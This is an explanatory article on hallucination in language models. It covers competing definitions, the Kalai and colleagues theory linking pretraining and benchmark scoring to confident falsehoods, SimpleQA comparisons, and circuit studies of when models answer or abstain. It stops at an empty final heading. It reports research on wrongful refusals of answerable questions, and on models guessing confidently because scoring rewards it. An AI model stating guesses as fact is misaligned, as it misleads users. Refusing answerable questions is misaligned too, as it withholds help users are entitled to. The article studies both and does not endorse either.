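# Hallucination in language models and how it is judged in forum debates about model quality

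## What does "hallucination" mean for a language model?

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. For example, a chatbot hallucinates when it gives a wrong birthday, cites a book that doesn't exist, or credits a real report with a conclusion the report doesn't contain. People disagree about what else the word should cover, and some would rather not use it at all.

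A language model is a program that predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. The model computes a probability for each possible next token based on all the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

The probabilities depend on billions of numerical parameters, which developers set in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text is not labeled true or false, so the model gets only examples of fluent language. The pretrained model continues documents well but answers questions poorly. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual steps: developers train the model on instructions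 paired with good responses, then adjust it so that its replies score well with a second model trained to predict which replies people prefer.

The finished assistant may answer only from its parameters, loosely called its memory, or it may also be given text, such as a document the user pastes in or the results of a web search. "Wrong" means something different in each case. A summary of a mistaken newspaper article can be faithful to the article but factually wrong, whereas an answer from memory has no supplied text to be faithful to.

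### The main definitions

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses "hallucination" for cases where a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true". Its staff asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation by Adam Tauman Kalai, one of their own researchers, and got three different titles, all wrong. The accompanying research paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), treats hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, which are one kind of error among several. A misspelling, for example, is an error but not a hallucination. A reply of "I don't know" is not a hallucination either, however unhelpful, because the model has abstained instead of confidently giving a false answer.

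This use of the word is fairly recent. When "hallucination" entered computing, it had a fairly positive meaning. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces it to Baker and Kanade's work in computer vision, where it described software designed to invent plausible detail missing from a blurred image. Researchers later applied the word to image-captioning programs that reported objects that weren't in the picture. In machine translation, according to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), it first meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence.

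The lasting distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations came from research on summaries. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, gave annotators 500 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries and asked them to mark every part of a summary that the article did not support. An *intrinsic* hallucination misrepresents material from the document. One system called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London when the article mentioned him only as a likely candidate. An *extrinsic* hallucination adds information that is not in the document. More than 70% of the machine-written summaries contained a hallucination of either kind, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were erroneous.

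The few remaining hallucinations were true. One system added that the mayoral election took place in 2016, which was correct but not in the article. Maynez and colleagues called this a "factual hallucination" and accepted it where it improved the summary. So in this tradition a hallucination can be true, which OpenAI's wording rules out.

Ji and colleagues gave what became the standard definition of hallucination, text that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", and distinguished more sharply between its two types. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when the source gives 2019 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved and the summary gives 2021. An extrinsic hallucination can't be checked against the source, as when the summary adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine and the source contains nothing about China.

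This scheme fit chatbots poorly, because they often answer without a source text. Huang and colleagues therefore divided hallucinations into two different categories. Factuality hallucinations conflict with real-world facts or invent facts that nobody can verify, as when a model blames the building of the Eiffel Tower for the extinction of a "Parisian tiger". Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's instruction, a supplied text, or the reply's own earlier steps. A statement that the supplied text does not support is a faithfulness hallucination even if it is true, and if it is false, it is a factuality hallucination as well. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still uses these two categories.

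Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a test developed largely at Meta, argue that factuality should not be part of the definition. They define a hallucination as output inconsistent with what the model had access to, meaning its training data or the text in front of it. In their example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, and it answers Tokyo. The answer is wrong, since Paris had hosted the Games that summer, but it isn't a hallucination, because the training data supported it. Conversely, a correct answer can be a hallucination. If a user supplies a document stating that the 2024 Games took place on Mars and asks where, according to the document, they were held, a model that answers "Paris" is hallucinating because it contradicts the document.

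Drawing the line here makes sense because a model can't be expected to reproduce facts that nobody gave it. But developers rarely publish their training data, so an outsider who catches a false statement usually can't tell whether it counts as a hallucination. Bang and colleagues get around this by taking test questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on, and by asking about things that don't exist.

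Liu and colleagues argue that all these definitions have the same structure and differ only in what they take as the truth. Someone first chooses a reference world (a document, an encyclopedia, the log of a computer system) and a policy for which source takes precedence when two conflict. Each claim in the model's reply is then labeled true, false or unknown, and the reply contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. In their example, a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where he lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. That reply is a hallucination if the reference world is the passage, but correct if it is the real world.

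This unifies less than it might seem to, though. Claims that nobody can check are classed as "unknown" rather than "false", so most extrinsic hallucinations no longer count as hallucinations unless one adds a rule that anything the source omits is false.

### Six bad answers

The differences are easier to see on a single invented case. A user wants help with some notes on a bridge and types three repair costs into the message. There is no attached document, no web search and no tool for running code. The reply contains six false statements, all in the same assured tone:

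- It gives 1931 as the year the bridge opened. The right year is 1934, and the training data have it.
- It cites a paper that nobody wrote.
- It cites a real paper for a finding that the paper doesn't contain.
- It adds up the three costs and gets the total wrong.
- It names as the bridge's current manager someone who left after the training data ended.
- It reports having run a script to check the total.

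The columns below use the definitions from OpenAI, the 2022 survey, Huang's group and *HalluLens*, in that order. Some verdicts are interpretations, since none of these works covers exactly this case.

| Bad answer | Confident falsehood | Unfaithful to a provided source | Factuality or faithfulness | Inconsistent with training data or input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | Yes | No source to compare | Factuality | Yes |
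| Nonexistent paper | Yes | No source to compare | Factuality | Yes |
| Real paper, invented finding | Yes | Only if the user attached the paper | Factuality; also faithfulness if attached | Yes |
| Faulty sum | Yes | Yes, it conflicts with the user's figures | Faithfulness | Probably |
| Outdated fact | Yes | No source to compare | Factuality | No |
| Claim to have run code | Yes | Only if the session record counts as a source | No clear place | Only if the session record counts as input |

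The entries in the second column are the most open to dispute. Ji and colleagues note that research on question answering often treats world knowledge as the source, and under that definition most of the entries could change to "yes". The faulty sum is listed under faithfulness because Huang and colleagues put a similar error there, a worked solution that correctly reaches 2*x* = 8 and then concludes that *x* = 3. They call it a logical inconsistency, though many people would call it bad arithmetic.

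The definitions disagree most clearly about the outdated fact. It misleads the user as much as the wrong date does, which is a reason to count it as a hallucination. But it needs a different remedy, because a web search would probably supply the new manager's name, whereas the model's training data already contained the right date. The definitions that count both answers are based on the effect on the user, while *HalluLens* classifies errors by what went wrong in the model.

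An invented finding attributed to a real paper deserves more suspicion than an invented paper, because someone has to read the paper to catch the error, not just confirm that it exists.

Most of these definitions were developed for documents and facts, so they fit poorly when a model makes a false report about its own actions, as with the script that never ran. Liu and colleagues' definition handles this case best, because the session log can serve as the reference world. Simon Willison, a programmer who keeps a widely read weblog, quotes a similar example from OpenAI's safety documentation for its "deep research" tool, in which testers reported hallucinations about access to specific external tools.

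### Has the word become useless?

Mike Caulfield, who teaches methods for checking online claims, complains that the "term hallucination has become nearly worthless in the LLM discourse" (quoted in Willison 2025, *Is the LLM response wrong, or have you just failed to iterate*). He says the word originally described something odd and not very human, the invention of material with no basis in any known source, but people then started applying it to any error or imperfect summary. He was discussing Google's AI search, which sometimes repeated misinformation about a photograph. Willison notes that those wrong answers correctly summarized web pages that were themselves wrong.

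Caulfield's history fits public talk better than research. Maynez's group was already calling a garbled summary a hallucination in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so "imperfect summary" is one of the older uses. Caulfield's complaint about present usage has better support. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Twenty-three thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four reported doing so in their own work.

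An earlier argument on Willison's weblog shows why the narrower usage matters. In December 2024, Google's AI overview gave a release date for a sequel to the Disney film *Encanto*. No sequel was scheduled, and the details came from a fan wiki of imaginary films. Willison called this a hallucination, and readers objected that the model had only summarized the text it received. He agreed about the model but still applied the word to the search product as a whole, because it was giving people false information. This seems right, since the summary contained a factuality error without a faithfulness error, and where the fault lies depends on whether one is judging the model or the system that chose its sources.

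### Confabulation

Others would rename the phenomenon "confabulation", the clinical term for the false accounts that some patients with brain damage give to fill gaps in their memory, with no intent to deceive. The term appeals because a hallucination in psychology is a false perception, and a model answering from its parameters isn't perceiving anything. "Confabulation" suggests instead that the model is filling gaps in its memory with fluent text. It also implies that the model isn't being dishonest, which some people will find too generous.

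Kim and colleagues think the term fits only some errors. To identify which, they propose taking a question the model confidently got wrong and asking it again in about ten rewordings that add no information. If no version produces the right answer and the model never expresses uncertainty, the error is a confabulation, meaning the knowledge is absent or out of reach. If some version succeeds, the error is a "semantic illusion". The name comes from an old finding in psychology that people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to answer "two", though they know it was Noah. In the bridge example, a model that answers 1931 to one wording and 1934 to another shows a semantic illusion. The error about the departed manager would most likely be a confabulation, since Kim's group names missing recent information as a typical cause. *HalluLens* wouldn't count that error as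 a hallucination of any kind.

The test is useful in practice because existing methods for correcting errors worked far better on illusions than on confabulations. But a single correct answer is weak evidence of knowledge. The two models the researchers report on here answered the median question in the "illusion" group correctly in only 17% and 13% of 30 rewordings. Some of those correct answers could be lucky guesses, particularly when a question has few plausible answers.

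### Bullshit

In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) reject both "lying" and "hallucinating". They prefer "bullshit", a term they take from Harry Frankfurt, who held that a liar misrepresents the facts or his own beliefs, while a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to. A bullshitter's statements needn't be false, according to the Frankfurt passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*.

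In *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, Humphries explains the paper's two grades of bullshit. Soft bullshit is anything produced without regard for the truth, while hard bullshit requires an attempt to deceive the audience about the nature of the enterprise. Soft bullshit is easier to attribute to a machine because it requires no intentions.

Hicks and colleagues object to "hallucination" because it implies a faculty that usually works. Someone who sees a dagger that isn't there has eyes that normally show him what is there. In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they argue that ChatGPT "never tries to represent the world", so its falsehoods are not lapses in a normally accurate process. They also think the choice of metaphor matters because, as they write in the paper, such descriptions guide how policymakers and the public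 understand a new technology.

Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit* objects that this view misreads both Frankfurt, whose project was a moral one, and the technology. The objection about the technology has some merit. "Produced without regard for the truth" is a fair description of pretraining, which rewards likely text, but a less fair one of post-training, where reducing hallucinations is often one of the goals, according to Kalai and colleagues.

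The philosophers could answer that training a system to be accurate doesn't make it care about accuracy. That is true, but a pocket calculator doesn't care either, and nobody calls its sums bullshit. If the calculator is exempt because its makers designed it to get sums right, then a language model's design matters too, including how closely post-training ties its output to the truth, which can be measured. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, prefers the term "shameless guesses", which is relevant to whether a hallucination is a lie.

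### Is everything a hallucination?

A more radical position keeps the word and applies it to all output. Its best-known statement is a December 2023 post by Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, reproduced in Willison (2023): "hallucination is all LLMs [large language models] do. They are dream machines." In Karpathy's account, the prompt starts a dream, the model continues it from a hazy recollection of its training text, and people say "hallucination" only when the dream becomes false. Glassner makes a similar case in *Chatbots Hallucinate Everything, Always*, but acknowledges that professionals also use the word in a narrower technical sense. KMWorld's *On Chat AI and BS* prefers "hallucination" to rival terms because a model fabricates its true answers in the same way as its false ones.

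Researchers have also used "hallucinate" without meaning it as a criticism. Maynez's group, for example, remarked in passing that open-ended writing, such as continuing a story, "requires the model to hallucinate text".

The claim is mostly right about the mechanism, and it corrects the common belief that a chatbot normally looks things up and occasionally malfunctions. When a model answers from memory, it looks nothing up and produces right and wrong dates alike by token-by-token prediction. But "the same way" holds only at a coarse level. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that a model's internal activations carry signals that help predict whether its answer is accurate, so true and false answers can also differ inside the model.

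The bigger problem with calling every output a hallucination is that the word no longer distinguishes false outputs from true ones. Whether a statement is true depends on how it compares with the world, and the same process can produce both true and false statements, just as one printing press can print an accurate atlas and a fraudulent one. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini answered 75% of the questions wrongly and gpt-5-thinking-mini 26%, mainly because the newer model abstained far more often. If every answer from both models counts as a hallucination, we need another word for this difference, which is the one a user would most want to know about.

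In the same post, Karpathy separated the bare model from the assistant, the product people use, and wrote that the assistant does have a hallucination problem and that developers should fix it. People ordinarily use "hallucination" in this second sense.

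## Why do language models state falsehoods with confidence?

Language models state falsehoods with confidence because pretraining teaches them to produce the right kind of text even when they lack the facts, and post-training doesn't reliably teach them to hold back. The best-developed version of this explanation comes from a September 2025 OpenAI preprint. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tightened the argument and added experiments in their *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

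### Why pretraining produces errors

Some false statements come from false training text. But the theory shows that a model should still produce false statements even if its training corpus contains no errors. Real corpora contain plenty of errors, so real models should do worse.

The central idea is that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as recognizing them. A language model gives every possible text a probability, so one can also use it as a judge: give it a statement, and count the verdict as "valid" if the probability is high enough. If the model turns out to be a poor judge, it must also write invalid statements fairly often. In symbols:

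$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

- $\text{err}$ is the probability that a text the model writes is an error.
- $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts, counting only plausible ones and ignoring gibberish.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the model's error rate as a judge ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Half the test items are valid texts drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. The verdict is "valid" whenever the model gives a text a probability above $1/|E|$.
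- $\delta$ measures miscalibration. Take all the texts above that cutoff, add up the probability the model gives them, and compare the total with their share of the training distribution. The difference is $\delta$.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing the test with what the model writes. The judge wrongly accepts a false text when the model gives it a probability above the cutoff. That text makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model writes it with probability above $1/|E|$, over twice as much. The judge wrongly rejects valid texts when their probabilities fall below the cutoff. If the model is calibrated, the texts below the cutoff must still have the right total probability. Valid texts can't account for much of it, since there are only $|V|$ of them and each gets at most $1/|E|$, so the rest must go to errors.

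For example, suppose a language consists only of birthday claims about 1,000 people, of which 1,000 are valid and 364,000 are false. A model that has learned the format but none of the dates gives every claim the same probability, 1/365,000. This is just under the cutoff of 1/364,000, so the judge rejects every claim. It is therefore right on the false half of the test and wrong on the valid half, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is one half. Since $\delta$ is zero, the bound is $1 - 1/364$, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

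If "I don't know" also counts as a valid text, a model that always writes it makes no errors. The model is still as bad at judging texts as before, because it gives every true birthday a probability of zero. But $\delta$ rises to 1, because the model puts all its probability on a text that the training distribution never produces. The bound then falls below zero and rules out no error rate. A model can therefore avoid errors by being badly calibrated, in the specific sense that it no longer matches its training text.

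Pretraining tends to keep a model calibrated, because it penalizes the model for giving low probability to text that actually occurs. If the texts above a given probability cutoff have too much or too little probability in total, scaling them all up or down by a common factor would reduce the penalty, so training that can make such adjustments tends to remove the error. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning afterwards made it less so.

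Models may well hallucinate partly because people rarely write "I don't know" on the internet, so models never learn to. This explanation is popular, and a commenter called mqus suggested it on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, in the thread about OpenAI's post. But the bound allows for a corpus with many abstentions, and Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding them, even while removing every falsehood, wouldn't solve most of the problem. The model would learn how often people abstain, which is different from learning to recognize when it doesn't know something.

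### Facts that appear once

The theory makes its most concrete prediction about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which can't be worked out from a pattern. Spelling does follow patterns, and models rarely misspell words. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The facts a model saw only once are used to estimate how many facts it has never seen, so the prediction would hold even if the model memorized every fact it saw once. The method goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species that appear in the log only once. Turing would estimate a 20% chance that the next sighting will be a new species. Likewise, if many birthdays appeared only once in the corpus, there must be many more that didn't appear at all, and the model can only guess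 those.

The exact statement has some correction terms. With $sr$ for the share of training examples that are facts appearing once, and $N$ for the number of examples, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; sr \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

Here $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for a birthday. For a calibrated model, $\delta$ is zero. With $sr = 0.20$ and 100 million examples, the lower bound on the error rate is $0.20 - 0.0055 - 0.0146$, or about 18%. With a million examples, the last correction is much larger and the bound drops to about 8%. The 20% figure is therefore an approximation that requires a lot of data. A matching result shows that some calibrated training method gets the error rate down to roughly 20%, so a much higher rate is not inevitable.

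The theorem assumes that each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and one way to write it. These assumptions fit birthdays quite well. They also fit country capitals, but the theorem predicts almost no errors there, because every capital appears many times and $sr$ is close to zero. Models do rarely get capitals wrong. Kalai and colleagues also cite an empirical study by Miao and Kearns that largely confirms the predicted relation between facts seen once, calibration and hallucination.

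Kalai and colleagues concede that fabricated references fit their explanation much less well. Authors, universities and journals all publicize their papers, so a typical reference should appear many times in the training data, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only sets a minimum, but something else must explain a good part of the problem. They suggest, without testing it, that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database, which seems plausible. They also infer that few references appear only once, but don't report measuring this, and some papers may get very little publicity.

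Other errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. OpenAI's preprint describes asking DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, so most of the letters don't reach it separately. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out a chain of thought, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. V3's error did not come from a missing fact, so adding facts to its training data would not have fixed it.

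### Why post-training leaves some of them in place

After pretraining, developers put a great deal of effort into making the assistant more truthful, and this works to some extent. Kalai and colleagues think it would work better if developers scored their models differently.

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with a probability $c$ of being right has an expected score of $c$ if it answers and zero if it abstains. Answering is better whenever $c$ is above zero, even when the model is guessing a birthday with a one-in-365 chance of being right. Nine of the ten prominent benchmarks that the preprint examined gave no credit for abstaining. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they end up favoring guessing.

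The proposed remedy is to take points off for wrong answers, and to tell the model how many. Pick a confidence threshold $t$. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. The expected score for answering is now

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is positive when $c(1-t) > (1-c)\,t$, which simplifies to $c > t$. So the model should answer only when its confidence $c$ exceeds the threshold $t$. The penalties for thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 are 1, 3 and 9 points. (The preprint mistakenly gives 2 for the 0.75 threshold, which the *Nature* version corrects.) The table shows the expected score for answering at various levels of confidence.

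| Threshold $t$ | Penalty | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Some exams already penalize wrong answers. The Hacker News commenter aleph_minus_one considered it rather American to assume that blank and wrong answers both score zero, and described a common alternative for questions with $N$ choices, in which a right answer earns $N-1$ points and a wrong one loses one point. In the terms used here, that is a threshold of $1/N$. Blind guessing scores zero on average, but anyone who can rule out a single option still benefits from guessing, so this scheme is much less strict than the thresholds in the table.

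Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty for a wrong answer, which they call an "open rubric". How confident a model should be before it answers depends on the use. A wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, but one about how many people an elevator can carry might do a lot. A model that isn't told which situation it is in can't choose a level of caution that is right for both.

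### The SimpleQA comparison

OpenAI's main example uses SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions. The full results for o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini show why ranking the two models by accuracy hides the difference between them. The table also includes a rerun from the *Nature* paper, with and without an instruction that removed the penalty for guessing.

| Test | Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
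|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| Rerun, ordinary questions | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Rerun, ordinary questions | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Rerun, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| Rerun, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In OpenAI's original comparison, o4-mini's accuracy is two points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini's. But o4-mini was right on only about 24% of the questions it attempted, against 46% for the newer model. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. Declining to answer every question would have scored zero, better than either model, which shows how hard these questions were for small models without web search.

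In the rerun, under instructions that put no penalty on wrong answers, GPT-5-mini went from answering 37% of the questions to answering nearly all of them. It gained about 6 points of correct answers and 56 points of wrong ones. If its other answers stayed roughly the same, it was right on only about 9% of the questions it had previously declined, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer, so it had mostly declined questions it would have gotten wrong. Its error rate also rose to about that of o4-mini, which suggests that GPT-5-mini's advantage came from choosing when to answer and had little to do with how much it knew.

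### Is scoring the whole explanation?

Several people in the Hacker News thread thought that OpenAI was overstating the influence of leaderboards. The commenter cainxinth said that business customers badly want reliability, and asked why a company that could train a model to admit ignorance would hold back for the sake of its rankings. The SimpleQA comparison strengthens this objection, because leaderboards evidently didn't stop OpenAI from releasing a model that abstained on half the questions and scored slightly lower as a result.

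Another commenter, didibus, offered a commercial explanation. Users get tired of a model that keeps declining to answer, and would often prefer that it try and let them judge the result. On this view, developers would face much the same temptation to build models that guess even if every benchmark changed its scoring. This seems partly right, and it is compatible with the theory, since users who reward attempts and overlook errors are applying the same scoring rule as the benchmarks. But changing the benchmarks would then remove only one source of the pressure to guess.

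Some experimental evidence also suggests that the scoring rule isn't the only cause. Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and told each model the penalty for a wrong answer in advance. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain every time. A model that accurately estimated its chances of being right and followed the stated rule would average at least zero. Either the models' estimates were wrong or they didn't act on them. DeepSeek-V3 showed the same fault when the researchers asked it for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

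That four-model experiment mainly tested which scoring rules would encourage developers to adopt a fix in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the fix reduced wrong answers but also lowered every model's accuracy, in Grok 4's case from 49% to 36%, so a developer judging by accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the penalty for a wrong answer, the fix improved all four models' scores at every penalty. With no penalty, the model used the comparison to choose the better answer instead of abstaining.

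This supports the claim about incentives, but it doesn't show that a model trained under the new rules would hallucinate less, because the experiment didn't involve training a model under either set of rules. The link between benchmark scoring and the behavior of finished models remains an inference from how developers are known to work. That inference is reasonable, but weaker than the mathematical argument about pretraining.

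### What happens inside the model

For abstention to work, something in the model has to distinguish questions it can answer from questions it can't. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this signal with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate directions that people can often interpret. They found directions that indicate whether the model recognizes an entity, such as an athlete or a film, as one it can recall facts about.

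These directions correlated with the model's knowledge, and intervening on them changed the chat model's tendency to refuse. The researchers had found the directions using the pretrained model, so post-training seems to have made use of an existing mechanism. The directions also disrupted the parts of the network that normally carry facts about an entity to the point where the answer begins.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published work in 2025 on circuits for known and unknown entities. A circuit is a set of network components that together produce some behavior. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this line of research as showing that hallucinations result when entity-recognition circuits misfire. This suggests that the model half-recognizes a name, treats it as familiar and then has nothing accurate to say about it.

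Nguyen and colleagues studied why a model answers even when it carries a signal that it shouldn't. They tested ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families, on three benchmarks that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones include questions with no definitive answer and questions about passages that leave out the needed information.

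Just before a model wrote its first token, researchers compared the score of the most likely token to begin an answer with that of the most likely token to begin an abstention. The difference, which they call the commit-abstain margin, correctly predicted whether the model would answer in 97.6% of cases. It also separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well. In a random pair with one question of each kind, the answerable question had the higher margin about 81% of the time, averaged across models and benchmarks. Even so, the margin favored answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

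The researchers then searched for the components responsible by learning which ones they could turn down without making the decision worse. In the median model, about 5% of components mattered. Those that promoted answering tended to be in earlier layers, and those that promoted abstention in later ones. They think the model builds momentum toward an answer, and that the correction often comes too late or is too weak.

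To test this, they intervened in both directions:

- Strengthening the abstention components by a factor of up to 3 reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised refusals of answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%.
- Strengthening the answering components did the reverse. Wrongful refusals fell from 32.0% to 21.0%, while answers to unanswerable questions rose from 29.6% to 41.8%.
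- With far greater amplification, the answering components almost eliminated wrongful refusals. The abstention components never came close to eliminating unsupported answers, even at a factor of 1,000.
- Removing the abstention components changed 17.1% of decisions from abstaining to answering, and 7.8% the other way.

The asymmetry under extreme amplification is the best evidence for the "too weak" account. The moderate results are less encouraging than they look, because each reduction in one kind of mistake came with a similar increase in the other. Moving a threshold would produce this pattern even if the model got no better at telling the questions apart.

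Oddly, removing the *answering* components also made the models answer more, with 31.7% of decisions switching from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% switching the other way. It badly damaged the separation between answerable and unanswerable questions too, so these components can't simply be pushing toward an answer. The search had selected them for contributing more on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, and perhaps their name should reflect that.

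A small separate classifier that read the circuit's activity was better at telling the questions apart. It made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own margin did, and cut wrongful refusals from 32.0% to 12.7%. The model evidently had the information but used it poorly. However, the study covers only questions that nobody could answer from what was given or known. It doesn't cover the standard example in the theory, a wrong birthday for someone whose birthday is on record. The classifier result also held in two models of 27 and 35 billion parameters, but these are still small by current standards, so the study leaves open whether much larger models work the same way.

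### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several papers claim to prove that language models will always hallucinate. No one has shown a flaw in the proofs, but their conclusions depend heavily on their definition of hallucination.

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) gives the best-known argument that language models will always state some falsehoods. It uses diagonalization, Cantor's method for showing that some infinities are larger than others. It puts all the models in one numbered list and all the possible questions in another. It then defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on, so every model is wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to each question is instead defined to differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, every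 model is wrong about infinitely many questions. The list can include every stage of every model's training, so more training doesn't help.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that developers should aim to reduce and manage hallucinations, since they can't eliminate them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the proof and emphasizes that it applies to any architecture, training procedure or prompt. It also acknowledges that the proof depends on a "ground-truth function" defined from outside the list of models.

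The proof defines the correct answers using the models' own answers, specifically to make the models wrong. A fact such as the capital of France doesn't depend on what any model says about it. The theorem establishes that no program can be right under every possible set of correct answers, but it doesn't establish how often a given program is wrong about the actual world.

The theorem also counts abstention as failure. It is so general that its list can include a program that replies "I don't know" to everything, and that program counts as hallucinating infinitely often, even though it never hallucinates in the ordinary sense of the word.

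Even without abstaining, a model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still rarely give a wrong answer. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time and so on. A model that answers the first 20 questions correctly and every later one incorrectly gives a wrong answer only about once in a million times. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a slightly stronger version of the diagonal theorem, then argues along roughly these lines that the worst case needn't trouble practitioners much.

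An earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala makes different assumptions. It concerns calibrated models, and it unusually defines a fact as whatever the distribution of documents contains, as *Innovation* (2026) explains. This definition is convenient for proofs, but it means that a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

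OpenAI replies that hallucinations are inevitable only for pretrained models, because an assistant can abstain. The OpenAI preprint describes a deliberately simple program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, says "I don't know" to anything else, and so never hallucinates. This example refutes the strongest version of the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. But the Hacker News commenter sfink compared the argument to denying that rain makes people wet on the grounds that they can check the forecast and stay indoors. A model can be certain and wrong, for instance because its training data were wrong, and abstaining when uncertain doesn't prevent those errors.

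The example is also a long way from a useful assistant. The preprint cites other researchers' theorems showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. In ordinary use, avoiding errors leads to unnecessary refusals. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) instructed two older OpenAI models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. Their hallucinations on a 50-item test fell from 38% and 30% to zero, but each model also declined one of the ten questions it could have answered. The test is too small for the exact numbers to mean much, but the direction of the change is consistent with the circuit experiments.

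For real assistants, the important question is how well they can estimate their own uncertainty, and no theorem settles that. The commenter mannykannot raised it with an example familiar to programmers, in which a model writing code calls a function that doesn't exist. Is the model any less certain about the invented function than about the real ones? Even if it is, "I don't know" would be a disappointing reply, because a competent programmer would check whether the function exists and write it if it doesn't.

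## How is a hallucination rate measured, and what does it say about a model?

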